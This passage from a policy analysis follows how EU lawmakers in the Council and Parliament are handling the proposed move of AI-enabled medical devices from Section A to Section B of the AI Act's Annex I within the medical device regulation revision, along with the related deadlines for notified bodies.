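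The Omnibus states that the AI Act complements product law, which was a central argument of the letter. This similarity doesn't prove that the letter influenced the law either, because CPME and HOPE had taken the argument from the official guidance of June 2025, which lawmakers could also read.

The letter's only traceable effect is that the April coalition relied on it. The coalition's record is mixed, because it had defended all of Section A and machinery was removed anyway. Showing that either letter changed the result would require evidence from inside the negotiations, such as a government or a group in Parliament changing its position and citing the doctors' arguments as the reason.

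CPME and HOPE also did not get everything they wanted, since Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit duties that they wanted applied in full.

### The device revision in the Council

In the Council, the working party on pharmaceuticals and medical devices handles the device revision, and health ministers take the decisions. The letter of 10 March went to a different group, the telecommunications working party. A government that defended Section A in the Omnibus is not legally bound to do so again, and its health ministry may see the matter differently from the ministry responsible for digital policy.

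Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, reported on progress in June. Its report, the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), presents the bill as part of the Commission's wider programme to make the EU more competitive. Member states welcomed the aims of encouraging innovation, reducing disproportionate burdens and making notified bodies' practice more uniform. But the text needed more work before they could agree on a position, according to a summary in EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. Among other things, they wanted the role of the European Medicines Agency clarified (Agence Europe's *Medical devices EU Member States support simplification of rules*).

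Ministers discussed the report later that month, and Paquiry's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices* describes what some of them wanted. Germany hoped for better access to innovative products without a loss of safety or supply. France was most concerned about shortages. It asked for companies to declare supply disruptions, for a map of Europe's device industry, and for stocks of devices at risk of running out. Ireland, which was about to chair the Council, promised to move quickly.

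These concerns matter for the AI question because ministers negotiate the bill as a whole. A government that dislikes Article 4, the short provision that moves devices to Section B, might still accept it in return for stronger measures against shortages.

Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) reported that health ministers meeting in Brussels on 8 December 2026 adopted a general approach, the Council's position for negotiations with Parliament. Cyprus's health minister, Neophytos Charalambides, welcomed the agreement and expected simpler procedures to help keep safety standards high and devices available. The article doesn't mention AI.

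The German testing association, the TÜV-Verband, was less pleased. In *Medizinprodukte*, a press statement of the same day, it welcomed progress on the reform but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent tests and lower safety requirements for AI. It proposed less testing and lower charges for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone.

That criticism does not show what ministers decided about Annex I. "Lower" AI requirements could mean that the Council kept the move to Section B, wrote weaker requirements into the MDR, or accepted the new classification rule, under which more software would avoid the high-risk category even in Section A. These outcomes would affect hospitals and patients very differently. Only the wording of the general approach can show whether Article 4 survived and what, if anything, the Council added alongside it.

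### The device revision in Parliament

Parliament's public health committee (SANT) is leading on the bill. In July 2026 it debated the draft report by its rapporteur, Oliver Schenk, and Tiemo Wölken objected to the report. The internal market committee's draft opinion on the bill opposed the move to Section B.

The draft opinion was prepared for the same committee that had jointly led work on the Omnibus in March, when Parliament voted to empty Section A. The draft and that vote may still be consistent, because Parliament's March text made the relevant high-risk requirements part of device law at once, and the Commission's device revision does not. By the time of the draft, lawmakers had also settled the issue for devices, and companies had begun to prepare for 2028 on that basis. The draft is only a proposal to the committee, and SANT doesn't have to follow the opinion even if the committee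 adopts it.

SANT has since approved its own changes to the bill. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with certain changes. That could be true whether or not it kept Article 4, which is only a short part of the bill. As with the Council, whether the article survived depends on the adopted wording.

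Parliament's earlier votes are a poor guide to what it will do next, because in March it wanted devices in Section B and in June it approved a law that kept them in Section A. Members who preferred the March solution could now try to add its key clause to the device revision, so that the high-risk requirements would count as MDR requirements from the day devices move to Section B. This would close the gap that most worries the German Medical Association, but it would still leave out hospitals' duties.

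### What has to happen next

Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. After a committee approves a text, the full Parliament can vote on it or let the committee start negotiations on that basis. Parliament then negotiates with the Council before the final votes on a common text.

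If both positions keep Article 4, the negotiators will have little reason to reopen the question, and the doctors' best hope would be stronger conditions, such as a deadline for new AI requirements. If only one keeps it, Article 4 will be open to bargaining, as Annex I was in April. If both delete it, devices will almost certainly stay in Section A.

The Commission also has some power here, because under the EU treaties the Council can normally change a Commission proposal against the Commission's will at this stage only if all member states agree. But the Commission usually accepts a compromise that Parliament and the Council both want, as it did with the move of machinery in the Omnibus, which it had not proposed. The Commission would also find it harder to insist on Article 4 after the Omnibus had settled the matter the other way.

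The device revision has no fixed deadline, but the dates in the Omnibus create time pressure. The Commission must adopt its delegated acts by August 2027. Notified bodies for devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and they will need to hire AI specialists before then. If the move to Section B were still possible at that point, some might hesitate to invest in a designation that they would soon no longer need. If devices then stayed in Section A, manufacturers could find too few qualified bodies.

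Under heavy time pressure, the Omnibus went from Parliament's amendments to entry into force in about four months. The device revision is longer and will probably take more time, but there are almost 20 months between the ministers' agreement and 2 August 2028. If lawmakers adopt the move and it takes effect before that date, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will never have applied to devices that are high-risk only under Article 6(1).
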